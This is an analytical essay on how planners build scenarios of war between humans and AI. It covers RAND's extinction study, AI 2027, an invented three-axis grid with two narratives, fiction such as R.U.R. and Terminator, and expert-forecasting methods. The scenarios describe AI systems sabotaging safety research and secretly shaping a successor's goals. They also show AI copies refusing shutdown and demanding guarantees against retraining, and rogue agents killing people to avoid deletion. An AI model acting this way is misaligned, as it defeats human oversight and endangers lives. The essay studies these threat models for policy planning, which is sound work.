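RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, is the clearest example of scenario building in this field. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, lead researcher Michael Vermeer explains that a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Extinction meant the death of every human being, so the collapse of civilisation did not count. The team asked only whether an AI system could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

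Vermeer and his colleagues examined three routes, namely nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate. Across all of them, they found four things that an AI system would need:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover it in time;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

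Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

The conclusions differed by route. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's main passages. The researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. They could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. They considered deliberate climate change a true extinction threat that might refute their hypothesis, although AI's part in it was unclear. Overall, they judged extinction by these routes implausible unless some actor intended it, and that actor would still have to overcome significant constraints. Vermeer's article is slightly less cautious about disease, calling it a plausible extinction threat.

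A list of necessary conditions is useful to officials because they can monitor each condition separately without agreeing on how likely the whole scenario is. For example, they can notice that AI systems are becoming less dependent on human maintenance without knowing whether the chance of extinction is 1 per cent or 10 per cent. Vermeer doubted that estimates of the overall probability were of much use to policymakers.

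The list depends on which routes RAND examined. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI system that had already taken control of society would not need any of the three routes. It could turn people against one another with ordinary force, as governments have done in past genocides, and it would have unlimited time. On this view, the decisive event is the earlier loss of control rather than the killing, and RAND did not set out to explain that loss. RAND's condition about intent also depends on the routes it examined. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of machines that crowd people out through commerce, everyone dies although nobody intends it.

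The choice of outcome matters just as much. Suppose the planner starts from a war in which AI systems have been fighting an army for three months. The AI systems must have kept their electricity and computers through the first human response, and must have some means of violence. People must still be able to resist, or the war would already be over. The two sides must also have failed to find terms that both trusted and preferred to fighting.

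Such a war could happen without two of RAND's four conditions. The AI side would not need the objective of extinction, because it could be fighting only to avoid deletion. It also would not need to survive without human engineers, because it could rely on engineers who lived in territory it controlled or whom it paid. A government that waited for all four conditions before preparing could therefore be in a major war while two of them were still unmet.

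### Writing one story forward

Backcasting produces conditions without dates or characters. Writing a narrative forward from the present requires deciding who learns what, in what order, and what they do about it.

The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published in April 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of its authors, said when they announced it that they were highly uncertain but hoped the story would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain comes close to automating all its programming in early 2027, and China steals its leading model. The AI systems then speed up their own development and within about a year surpass the best humans at every mental task. OpenBrain finds signs that they are sabotaging safety research, and a committee of company and government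 officials votes on whether to slow down.

The story has two endings. If the committee decides to keep racing, the AI systems pass their own goals to their successors, spread through government and industry, and kill almost everyone in 2030. If it decides to slow down, the company spends a few months moving to a safer design, and the design happens to work.

In AXRP's podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland described how the team wrote the scenario. He wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. Thomas Larsen joined around mid-2024, and Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the team also drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, and hundreds of people reviewed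 the text. The team offered $2,500 to anyone who wrote a good alternative scenario.

AI 2027 came with numerical forecasts, but its story was only partly based on them. The team made the forecast of computing power early and built it into the plot. For the AI systems' goals, they listed several hypotheses and used the one they found most likely, which Lifland remembers giving only about 10 or 20 per cent. The forecasts of when superhuman AI would arrive came later and mostly explained a date the team had already chosen. Kokotajlo's own median date had moved later by the time of publication, but the team made few changes because moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant extensive rewriting. Any long narrative has this problem, since every chapter makes the early assumptions harder to revise.

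AXRP's interview also discusses how choosing the most likely event at every step makes a scenario too normal. Lifland imagines that something extraordinary has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will leave it out every time, although the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about two in three. Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more strange events, even though critics could have attacked each one as improbable.

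The authors considered the racing ending more likely. They wrote the other partly to show what success would require and partly so that readers would not think they were certain of disaster. They also tried for some time to write a version in which humanity could survive even if a few months were not enough to make AI safe, but could not make the international politics believable. Four writers' failure to imagine a route is weak evidence that none exists, but the attempt showed them which part of the problem they had no answer to, which a grid would not have done.

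Although many people die in *AI 2027*, it contains no war between humans and AI in Goldstein's sense, at least as Lifland describes it. The AI systems wait until they can survive without people, which is one of RAND's four conditions, and by then nobody can fight back. A planner who treated it as the standard scenario would prepare for concealment and sudden defeat, and might never consider a ceasefire.

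#### How well has it held up?

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the opening of the story with actual events. It estimated that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the story's pace, and found most of the qualitative predictions on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, against June in the story. The leading company in the story was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the paper put the real lead at two months at most.

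The 65 per cent figure depends on the scoring method. The average over individual predictions was 75 per cent, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead. The length of the coding tasks that AI systems could complete had grown at 104 per cent of the pace in the authors' original model, or 66 per cent of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. The authors scored their own predictions, though they published a spreadsheet of the quantitative ones for others to check.

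If progress continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the step from fully automated programming to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. An expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

None of these results test the story's account of conflict. In a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, one reader pointed out that nobody can grade the claim that a model was aligned until something goes badly wrong. The AI Futures Project starts its exercises in April 2027 of the story because it considers that the last point anywhere close to a robust prediction. A reviewer in Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* recommended reading the scenario both as a forecast and as speculative fiction. Reading it as a forecast suits the events of 2025, which anyone can now check, much better than those of 2030.

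Other stories don't claim to get the details right. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell one about an AI takeover to illustrate their argument. Showing that one step in the story is unlikely weakens the argument only if the argument depends on that step. *AI 2027* was offered as a prediction, so a wrong date or revenue figure does count against it. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) interview with Kokotajlo, the same team's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a proposal rather than a prediction. The relevant test for the plan is whether governments could carry it out.

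Each detail added to a story makes the whole less likely, though it can make the story seem more probable. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop Materials and Learnings* describes a workshop that used a partial remedy. Participants each wrote a story in five stages, from the present to superintelligence, and then reviewed one another's work in groups of three. Reviewers asked how their own forecasts would change if they had watched the story come true up to a given stage. A writer of war scenarios could similarly ask a colleague how likely war would seem after each stage. If the colleague's estimate hardly changes until the fighting starts, the earlier stages have not explained the war.

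### A worked example with three axes

Planners can combine these methods by sampling a few axes to find contrasting situations, then writing narratives for the most useful ones. The invented example below uses three axes, each defined strictly enough for two people to agree on how to apply it.

The AI side is *unified* if one leadership can order all its systems to stop fighting, and *scattered* if nobody can. Its power grows *fast* if its chance of winning a war rises by at least 0.3 within a year, and otherwise *slowly*. People identify it *early* if governments know they face AI systems with their own goals before they first use force, and *late* if they find out afterwards. In every case the AI side starts with roughly human-level power, and no state fights for it.

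| AI side | Power grows | People identify it | The main difficulty for governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified | Fast | Early | They know their opponent and have a strong motive to attack before it grows. |
| Unified | Fast | Late | By the time they know whom they are fighting, the AI side may be able to dictate terms. |
| Unified | Slowly | Early | They have years to bargain, but each dispute over an off-switch or new computers could start a war. |
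| Unified | Slowly | Late | They discover an opponent that already runs services on which they depend. |
| Scattered | Fast | Early | They could make a truce with one group while others continue to gain strength and attack. |
| Scattered | Fast | Late | They face several growing opponents and may already have retaliated against the wrong one. |
| Scattered | Slowly | Early | They face a long campaign against small groups, with no single battle that could end it. |
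| Scattered | Slowly | Late | They mistake years of sabotage for crime, accidents or foreign attacks. |

Some of these cells are more likely than others. Fast growth leaves people less time to identify the AI side, so early identification should be rarer in the fast cases. Some planners would discard the cell in which a unified AI side grows slowly and stays hidden, because keeping the secret for years seems implausible. Discarding it would leave out the case in which governments depend most heavily on their opponent when the war begins.

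The two narratives below differ on all three axes.

#### Unified, fast and early

A company discovers that its most capable system, which runs as thousands of copies in several countries, has been altering the training of its successor so that the successor will share its goals. The company tells the government within days, and the government orders a shutdown. The copies refuse and offer to keep working in return for a fixed share of the company's computers and a guarantee against retraining.

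Government advisers put the AI side's chance of winning a war at 0.3 now and 0.7 by the autumn, when the successor will be ready. If each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, war now is worth 0.6 to the humans, while a settlement in the autumn would leave them with 0.4 at most. The offer looks acceptable today, but nobody could hold the AI side to it in the autumn. The cabinet therefore sends troops to seize the data centres on its territory. The AI side retaliates by attacking transport and electricity networks, and several thousand people die in the first week. Neighbouring governments have to decide whether to attack the copies on their own soil, which have so far not harmed their citizens.

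The cabinet had two other choices. It could have waited for its neighbours to join the attack, but the copies might have learned of the plan in the meantime. It could also have accepted the offer on condition that inspectors halted the successor's training. It rejected inspection because no organisation had the staff or legal access to carry it out.

After six weeks the AI side has lost half its computers and cannot obtain new chips. Neither side expects the AI to grow much stronger, so the humans no longer have a reason to fight now rather than later. The AI's leadership orders every copy to stop fighting, and in return keeps a fixed number of data centres under international inspection. The peace will last only as long as the inspectors can detect secret training.

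#### Scattered, slow and late

Over five years, hundreds of AI agents lose their owners, mostly because companies go bankrupt and nobody switches off the software. The agents sell services online and rent their own servers. They have different goals and no common leader. When hosting companies start closing accounts that have no human owner, some of the agents respond with sabotage, and an industrial accident kills 40 people.

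Police in the first country affected treat the sabotage as organised crime. A neighbouring government has similar accidents and blames a hostile state because some of the servers involved are located there. It bombs one of that state's military bases, and the two states fight for three months. The sabotage continues in both states during the war and after the ceasefire. Investigators compare records only after the ceasefire, and they conclude that neither state was responsible. By this time, AI agents in a dozen countries are attacking hosting companies and the police who protect them.

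The two governments must decide whether to share intelligence with a country they were bombing a month earlier. They must also choose between shutting down all rented servers, which hospitals and banks depend on, and checking customers one by one. They choose the checks, which keep the hospitals running but give the agents time to prepare more attacks. Thousands of people die over the next two years.

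The war has no armistice because nobody can surrender on behalf of all the agents. Some groups accept registration and supervised work, while others fight until they lose their last server. One government declares the war over after 12 months without a killing and gives up its emergency powers. Its neighbour keeps its own emergency powers for another three years, although the attacks have stopped there too.

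Inspectors ready to verify that training had stopped might have prevented the six-week war, but they would have been almost useless against the scattered agents. In that second scenario, a prior agreement to compare records before retaliating could have kept the two governments from fighting each other. Both scenarios also depend on the assumptions the example held fixed. If a government hired the scattered agents to sabotage a rival, its neighbours would be partly right to blame it, and comparing records might lead to a larger war.

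### Testing the result

Planners can check whether a finished scenario is coherent by removing one event at a time. Without the bombing of the military base, the two states would not have gone to war, but the agents would still have attacked the hosting companies, so the bombing does not explain the war with the agents. An event is unnecessary to the causal story if removing it changes nothing later. If nothing earlier makes an event likely, the writer has to supply a cause or acknowledge that it happens by chance.

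Assumptions also need to be stated explicitly, and numbers make this easier. The six-week war depends on the advisers' belief that the AI side's chance of winning would reach 0.7. If they had expected only 0.4, the case for attacking at once would have been much weaker. A writer who says only that the AI side was "growing rapidly" leaves this assumption out.

A planning scenario should also bear on a real choice that someone with authority faces. Before writing anything, the Centre for Future Generations asked whether a change in each of its variables would alter an important decision. Once the story is finished, the planner can ask which official would act differently after reading it. Shell's first French scenarios failed this test because managers learned from them only that the future was uncertain. A minister who read the six-week war scenario could decide this year whether to fund an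 inspectorate.

The end of the conflict deserves as much work as its outbreak. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which compares broad strategies for governing AI, examines what would make each scenario viable, its main difficulties and what a successful end-state would look like. For a war, an end-state has to specify who can order a halt, what each side keeps and how each would detect cheating by the other. A scenario that stops after the first attack omits all of this, the part for which a government would most need a plan.

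If the humans lose, the writer should identify the last decision that could have changed the result. Lifland thinks that once misaligned systems run everything and everyone defers to them, the outcome is overdetermined. In the racing ending of *AI 2027*, the committee's vote in 2027 therefore matters far more than anything people do in 2030.

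## What can fiction contribute, and where does it mislead?

Yudkowsky (2007) wrote in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that when he tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half the time they first mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. Officials who plan for conflict with AI have probably seen the same films. At least one defence ministry has also hired novelists to imagine future wars, and scholars of war have begun to put short stories in their articles.

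### The plot of machine revolt

*Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Butler that a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed in June 1863, is an early version of the plot without a revolt. Butler argued that machines were developing far faster than plants or animals and would one day replace humans as the dominant form of life. His machines have no leader or hostile motive. They look after people much as people look after horses and dogs, because they need people to build, feed and repair them. They gain power only because more people every day spend their lives tending them. The only call to arms comes from Butler, who urges his readers to declare war on every machine immediately and adds that if they find this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

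The letter is partly a joke, but it describes both a preventive war against a peaceful rival and the alternative, a gradual loss of control without fighting.

The machines do revolt in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Čapek that brought the word "robot" into English. A company on an island makes artificial workers and sells them worldwide. One of its scientists, Dr Gall, secretly makes some of them more like humans, and these robots come to resent taking orders. One of them, Radius, says he wants to be "master over people". The robots unite when an organisation founded in Le Havre issues a manifesto that calls humans parasites and orders robots everywhere to kill them.

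Humans had armed the robots before the revolt. When American workers smashed the robots that threatened their jobs, people gave the robots guns to defend themselves, and governments later bought robots as soldiers. By the time of the revolt, robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. They seize the weapons, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships, and leave only one human alive.

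In *The Terminator* (1984) and its 1991 sequel, the enemy is Skynet, a single, unified computer network that the American military has put in control of its strategic weapons. When Skynet becomes self-aware, its frightened operators try to switch it off. To survive, it fires nuclear missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in America. Later it builds robots to hunt the survivors, who fight for decades and finally win.

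Across these three versions, the machines become more united and depend less on people, so the two sides have less to bargain over. Butler's machines need human labour, and Čapek's robots need the instructions for making more robots. Skynet needs almost nothing from humans except a promise not to switch it off, which its operators never offer.

### When fiction reached governments

*WarGames*, released in June 1983, is the film most often credited with changing government policy. In it, a teenager uses a home computer and a telephone line to reach a military computer, starts what he thinks is a game, and nearly causes a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on its opening weekend. According to Fred Kaplan's history of cyberwar, *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the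 Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and said the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which set a national policy for protecting government computers and communications and gave the National Security Agency a leading role.

The directive is a public document. The film's influence on Congress is also documented in a House committee report on a 1984 computer-crime bill, which cited *WarGames* as a realistic picture of how a home computer could dial into other systems. The exchange between Reagan and Vessey rests on later accounts of private conversations. Even if those accounts are accurate, the government might have issued a similar directive without the film. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned about the weakness in 1967, and in the summer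 of 1983 the press widely reported that young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into computers at Los Alamos and elsewhere. The film probably drew a president's attention to a problem that specialists already understood.

NSDD-145, the 1984 US computer security directive that followed the film *WarGames*, dealt with intruders and eavesdroppers, the part of the plot that matched a known weakness. It did not address the film's most frightening idea, a computer that tries to launch the missiles itself. Many in Congress disliked that the directive gave an intelligence agency authority over civilian computers, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 gave much of that responsibility to a civilian standards body.

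In 2019 the French defence ministry's innovation agency announced plans for a "Red Team" of science-fiction writers. About ten writers and artists then worked with the Paris university PSL until 2023, inventing threats that France might face between 2030 and 2060. One published scenario has a nation of pirates living at sea, and another has a society whose members live in separate digital realities. The programme is evidence that a ministry wanted fiction and paid for it, but not that the fiction changed any decisions. Its effect on French military plans is hard to trace because the ministry kept some of the work secret.

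Fiction can also serve people who have already chosen a policy. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, gives the example of *Ghost Fleet*, a 2015 novel by P. W. Singer and August Cole about a war between the United States and China. American think tanks used it to argue that President Obama should shift the country's attention to Asia faster. Johnson connects the case to groupthink, because many fictional wars with China repeat what Washington already believes about China.

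### Stories made for planners

Singer and Cole call their method fictional intelligence, or FICINT. The writer researches a subject as an analyst would, then presents the findings as a story. Any technology in the story must already exist or be in development. Their novel *Ghost Fleet* has hundreds of endnotes citing sources for its weapons and events.

Science-fiction prototyping began in industry. Brian David Johnson, then the futurist at the chip maker Intel, set out the method in a 2011 book. The writer chooses a technology, builds a world, introduces the technology into it, and follows the effects on ordinary people until they have to change how they live. The designers then ask what they have learned and whether to build the product differently.

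Brian David Johnson later adapted the method for security planning at Arizona State University, where he called it threatcasting. Small groups read research from several fields and invent a person living in a particular place about ten years in the future. They describe a threat as that person would experience it, then work backwards to find what could have prevented it. They distinguish gates, which are things defenders can control, from flags, which are outside events that would indicate the threat was approaching.

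For a conflict with AI, a group might invent a port manager in 2036 whose cranes stop because the AI agents running them refuse to work until a court cancels an order to delete them. One gate would be a contract requiring the port to keep enough trained staff to work the cranes by hand. One flag would be agents at different ports refusing the same jobs on the same day. Starting with the port manager forces the group to decide whom she would call and whether that person could help.

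It is less clear whether these methods lead to better decisions. James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen says that fictional intelligence has become popular with policymakers, but that researchers still need to compare its usefulness with that of wargames and other methods. He also cites psychology studies in which exercising the imagination sped up the brain's preparation for unexpected change, but these studies do not show that a minister who reads a story will respond better to a crisis.

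### Two rival superintelligences

The military theorist Ben Zweibelson opens *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for Marine Corps University Press, with a fictional scenario. The United States and China both develop AGI by 2027, under Western rules that forbid any such system to harm a human being. The American system brings extraordinary wealth, then asks for control of all the country's defences, insisting that nothing else can stop a Chinese attack. It takes control on 27 May 2030. Within 12 hours the Chinese system concludes that it faces an almost certain threat and attacks. The two systems destroy each other along with nearly all advanced technology. People return overnight to seventeenth-century conditions, and neither country knows who won.

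The most useful part of the story is the rule against harming humans, which would look like a strength on a list of safeguards. Both systems appear to obey it, but it protects hardly anyone because it does not cover the machines and networks that keep people alive. A government could also use the story to examine whether to hand over its defences when a rival may see the handover as a reason to strike first.

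Neither system is fighting humans, so the story does not depict a severe human-AI conflict. It also doesn't illustrate "phantasmal war", the idea Zweibelson wants it to introduce. In such a war, an AGI floods a society with convincing falsehoods until people no longer share a sense of what is real. Soldiers never leave their barracks, and the losing side may not realise that it has lost. The damage in the story is physical, and everyone would notice it within hours. The story also leaves out the millions of people who would soon die without modern farming and medicine. Phantasmal war is hard to plan for, because if its victims cannot tell that it is happening, a planner cannot say what evidence would show that it is not.

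The predicted dates deserve little weight. In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, Zweibelson (2023) thought general AI was decades away, if it was possible at all, and expected some critics to dismiss his subject as science fiction. Three years later, he expected general AI within a decade.

### A nuclear war in 85 minutes

James Johnson's two stories concern an older problem in nuclear strategy, the stability–instability paradox. If two states can destroy each other, neither wants an all-out war, so each may feel safer starting a small one. The usual view is that fear of nuclear war keeps these conflicts small. Johnson prefers the view that every small conflict between nuclear powers carries some risk of getting out of control, and that states exploit this risk to win concessions. No two nuclear powers have fought a war that relied heavily on AI, so Johnson imagines two such wars in his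 stories.

In the first scenario, a Taiwanese patrol boat sinks an unmanned Chinese vessel at 06:30 one day in 2030. The United States and China both use AI systems to advise their leaders, and each system interprets the other side's precautions as preparations for an attack. The United States sends a bomber over the Taiwan Strait at 07:25. At 07:50 Chinese leaders approve a conventional strike that their system recommended, and five minutes later the American system recommends a limited nuclear response. Millions die. Neither side uses fully autonomous weapons, and national leaders authorise the attacks.

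The second story begins with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Chinese drones lose contact with their controllers and attack an American aircraft carrier on their own. The United States bombs a naval base that also houses China's nuclear submarines, and China takes this as an attack on its nuclear deterrent. China then explodes a nuclear weapon high above the ocean near Hawaii as a warning.

In both of Johnson's stories, AI systems are tools and do not turn against humanity. The stories are still useful to a planner because Johnson lists four assumptions and a hypothesis before each one, so readers can change an assumption and work out what would follow. For example, the first crisis would probably have moved more slowly if neither country had connected an AI adviser to its nuclear command system. The timetable also shows how few minutes anyone had to telephone the other side.

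Johnson complains that fiction about future war rarely considers how the fighting would end, but his first story covers the ceasefire in half a sentence. Its dates also conflict, since leaders authorise the nuclear exchange on 12 December in a crisis that begins on 14 June and lasts only hours. More seriously, he concludes that the article "finds support" for his preferred view of the paradox, although he says early on that the stories are meant to illustrate and test assumptions, not to prove anything. A plausible story may reveal a route to war that other scholars have overlooked, but it cannot show how often events would take that route, because the author decides whether the story ends in nuclear war.

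### The burnt manuscript

Fiction can show how an advantage on a planner's list might be lost. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, robots cannot make more robots without a manuscript that the company keeps in a strongbox. A planner could count that dependence as a human advantage. In the play, the humans hope to trade the manuscript for their lives, but one of them has already burned it, and the robots kill all but one person.

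In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the managers of a robot company plan to escape a revolt by warship, taking the manuscript that explains how to make robots. They expect to be dictating terms to the robots within a month. They don't tell Helena, the general manager's wife, about the revolt or the plan because they don't want to worry her. When she learns that no more human babies are being born and that scientists blame the manufacture of robots, she burns the manuscript. The managers lose a strong bargaining position because they kept their plan secret from someone who could destroy the manuscript it depended on.

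The play also explains why production continues for so long. Everyone can see the danger, but the people who could stop production all gain from continuing it. Universities petition for limits, but the shareholders refuse, and Gall tells Helena that people would stone anyone who demanded a complete stop. Governments want more robots for their armies, and manufacturers want more for their factories.

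Even after news of the revolt, the general manager, Domin, plans to expand. He wants a factory in every country, making robots of different colours and languages that will hate one another and so never unite. This might prevent another worldwide revolt, but it would also give each country an army of robots that hated its neighbours' robots. Someone could put "prevent AI systems from coordinating" on a list of policies without thinking about the second effect.

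Čapek invented the story, so the play is not evidence of how a real company would behave. It does suggest questions to ask one, such as who knows about its means of stopping a system and who would lose money if it used them.

### Good-story bias

Stories of AI revolt can distort planners' judgement, apart from any effect they have on AI systems trained on them. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argues that if films and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, futures that make good stories will seem more likely than they are. He implies that films rarely show humankind suddenly dying out, with no warning and no successor, because it would not be much fun to watch, even though it may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots. He calls this distortion good-story bias and suggests giving more weight to dull possibilities and less to exciting ones.

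A long war between humans and AI suits fiction because it has battles, two sides and an uncertain result. A sudden defeat has none of these, and neither does a slow loss of economic power. War therefore comes to mind more easily, but that gives planners no reason to think it more likely.

Bostrom thinks that correcting for a bias toward scenarios that make good stories might raise the total probability of human extinction or a comparable disaster. The correction could also lower that probability, because a film in which engineers find a dangerous fault and repair it the next day would be dull too. The argument indicates whether to raise or lower the probability of a particular scenario, but not by how much. Bostrom also presents the bias as a supposition and describes the evidence on how people misjudge risks as ambiguous.

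Some stories avoid the most obvious form of the bias. Humans lose completely in *R.U.R.* and in the racing ending of *AI 2027*. But both have a successor to humanity and give the audience plenty to watch before the end.

### Treating stories as evidence

Yudkowsky thinks correcting for drama is not enough. A forecaster can give one possibility a 30 per cent chance and another 20 per cent, but a novelist has to choose one and fill in the details. Even a careful novelist therefore leaves out the uncertainty that a forecast should express.

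He also notices that people use films as if they were historical cases. Few viewers of *The Terminator* took shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of its nuclear war, yet when someone proposes building a very intelligent machine, others point out that this led to nuclear war in the film.

Yudkowsky explains the mistake in terms of information. Suppose a detailed future is one of 2^100 equally likely possibilities, and each bit of evidence doubles its odds. After 98 bits, the odds are about 1 to 4, high enough to deserve serious discussion. Six more bits would make them 16 to 1 in favour. So it takes nearly all the evidence to pick out this future from the others. Someone who starts by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has picked out a future without that evidence.

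A planner can reply that scenarios are for testing plans, so they do not need 98 bits of evidence. This answers the objection about probability, but not Yudkowsky's other objection, that a familiar story determines which questions people ask. A group that starts from marching robots will discuss who would win, and may never discuss how different kinds of AI system might behave or what people could do before any of them became dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks the worst effect of borrowed stories is that people stop using their own imaginations.

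### What a planner can take from Skynet

In *Terminator 2* (1991), the military gives a computer called Skynet control of nuclear weapons. Skynet comes to value its own survival, and when its operators try to switch it off, it starts a nuclear war to stop them. The survivors defeat it after decades of fighting.

Good-story bias is the most likely explanation for the last step. Zweibelson says that the human victories in Hollywood films will not carry over to a real war with AGI, though he asserts this more than he proves it. The length of the war is also suspicious. A nuclear exchange would destroy many of the power stations and kill many of the engineers that a computer network needs. If Skynet could manage without them, it would have little trouble killing the scattered survivors. If it could not, it might stop working within days. Either way, there would be little war to film. Decades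 of fighting require an enemy that can survive a nuclear war but cannot defeat the remaining humans, and a planner should ask for a reason to expect that balance.

By Yudkowsky's standard, the film is not evidence for any of the other steps either, so a planner needs separate grounds for each one. Salib and Goldstein offer such grounds for the fourth step. They argue that an AI system facing deletion would have a reason to resist. The first step depends on what governments decide, so planners can examine military rules and equipment to see whether it is becoming more likely.

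In *Terminator 2*, Skynet's operators try to switch it off while it still controls American missiles, so a plan should specify who takes back control of dangerous equipment and whether they must do so before a shutdown. Skynet then fires the missiles at Russia, so a plan should also specify how the US government would convince Russia within minutes that no American ordered the attack.

The planner can test whether these questions depend on the film by replacing Skynet with a less dramatic system, such as one that runs a country's fuel deliveries. The question about Moscow then applies only if the system can harm another country. The operators would still face the question about shutdown, because they would need people ready to take over the deliveries before they switched the system off.

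## How far can expert judgement about such scenarios be trusted?

Nobody can check expert forecasts of war between humans and AI systems against outcomes, because no such war has happened. In many other fields, experts' forecasts can be checked. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts anyone can see whether it rained on about 70 per cent of the days to which she gave a 70 per cent chance of rain.

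Years without a war between humans and AI systems would do little to show which experts' forecasts are better. Suppose a pessimist gives such a war a 10 per cent chance in the next decade and an optimist gives it 1 per cent. If the decade passes peacefully, the optimist gave that outcome 99 per cent and the pessimist gave it 90 per cent, so the result favours the optimist by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

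Sarma and colleagues describe the same problem with forecasts of when AGI will arrive. They cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. They also warn that someone who is good at short-term, well-defined questions, such as whether an AI system will reach a certain test score within a year, may be poor at long-term, vague ones.

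### Which experts to ask

In the invented six-week war, a cabinet seizes data centres because it fears an AI system's successor. Machine-learning researchers would know most about whether the system's copies could work together and how much stronger the successor might be. Military strategists have studied how governments misread each other in a crisis and how a limited attack spreads. Political scientists can compare how earlier wars started and ended. Emergency managers have kept hospitals open when the power failed.

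Experts would all have to reason from cases that differ from a conflict with advanced AI. Strategists and political scientists have studied human opponents. Emergency managers mostly deal with floods, fires and breakdowns, which do not adapt to the response. Even so, their experience is relevant well before any war. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as an emergency-planning problem because failures of advanced AI could disrupt several essential services at once.

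National security officials would make many of the decisions, and they are unsure about the technology. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 current and former officials, officers and specialists between April and July 2026. It asked the cybersecurity specialists among them whether operators could regain control of a rogue AI system in their field. Forty-eight per cent said it would depend entirely on how the system was set up, 28 per cent were somewhat confident, 26 per cent were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and nobody was highly confident. According to the think tank's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), some respondents complained that senior officials lacked technical expertise and relied on the industry's own claims. The release also says that developers lost control of advanced models in several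 incidents after the survey closed, so the answers may already be out of date.

A planner who consults all these people still has to decide whom to believe when they disagree. Sarma and colleagues know of no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers against superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments who usually have no special knowledge of AI. The nearest evidence they cite is an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Both groups underestimated progress on a mathematics test. By the second year the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. This is a reason to trust the researchers more about test scores, but not about whether a cabinet would order an attack.

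Long discussion doesn't necessarily resolve disagreement either. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debate catastrophic risks in four stages. Sarma and colleagues note that the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI at the end.

### Delphi and Cooke's method

RAND researchers developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get a group judgement without the pressures of a meeting, where the most senior or talkative person can sway everyone else. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind them, and each expert may revise their answers. After a few rounds, the organisers report the final answers and any remaining disagreement.

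*An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 at the end. No such war had been fought, so nobody could tell whether the answers had also moved closer to the truth. People may change their answers because they have heard a good argument or because they dislike being the odd one out, and the final numbers look the same in both cases.

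Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk analysis, proposed testing experts before relying on them. In the method described in his *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), experts answer questions from their own field whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. For each question, the expert gives three numbers, and the true answer should have a 5 per cent chance of falling below the lowest, a 50 per cent chance of falling below the middle one and a 95 per cent chance of falling below the highest.

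With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer below her lowest number, nine between the lowest and the middle, nine between the middle and the highest, and one above the highest. An overconfident expert might instead have counts of 6, 4, 4 and 6. His score is calculated from s, the share of answers in each of the four bands, and p, the share that should be there (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05). The sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four bands is about 0.75, and multiplying it by twice the number of questions gives about 30. His calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, which is about one in a million based on a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

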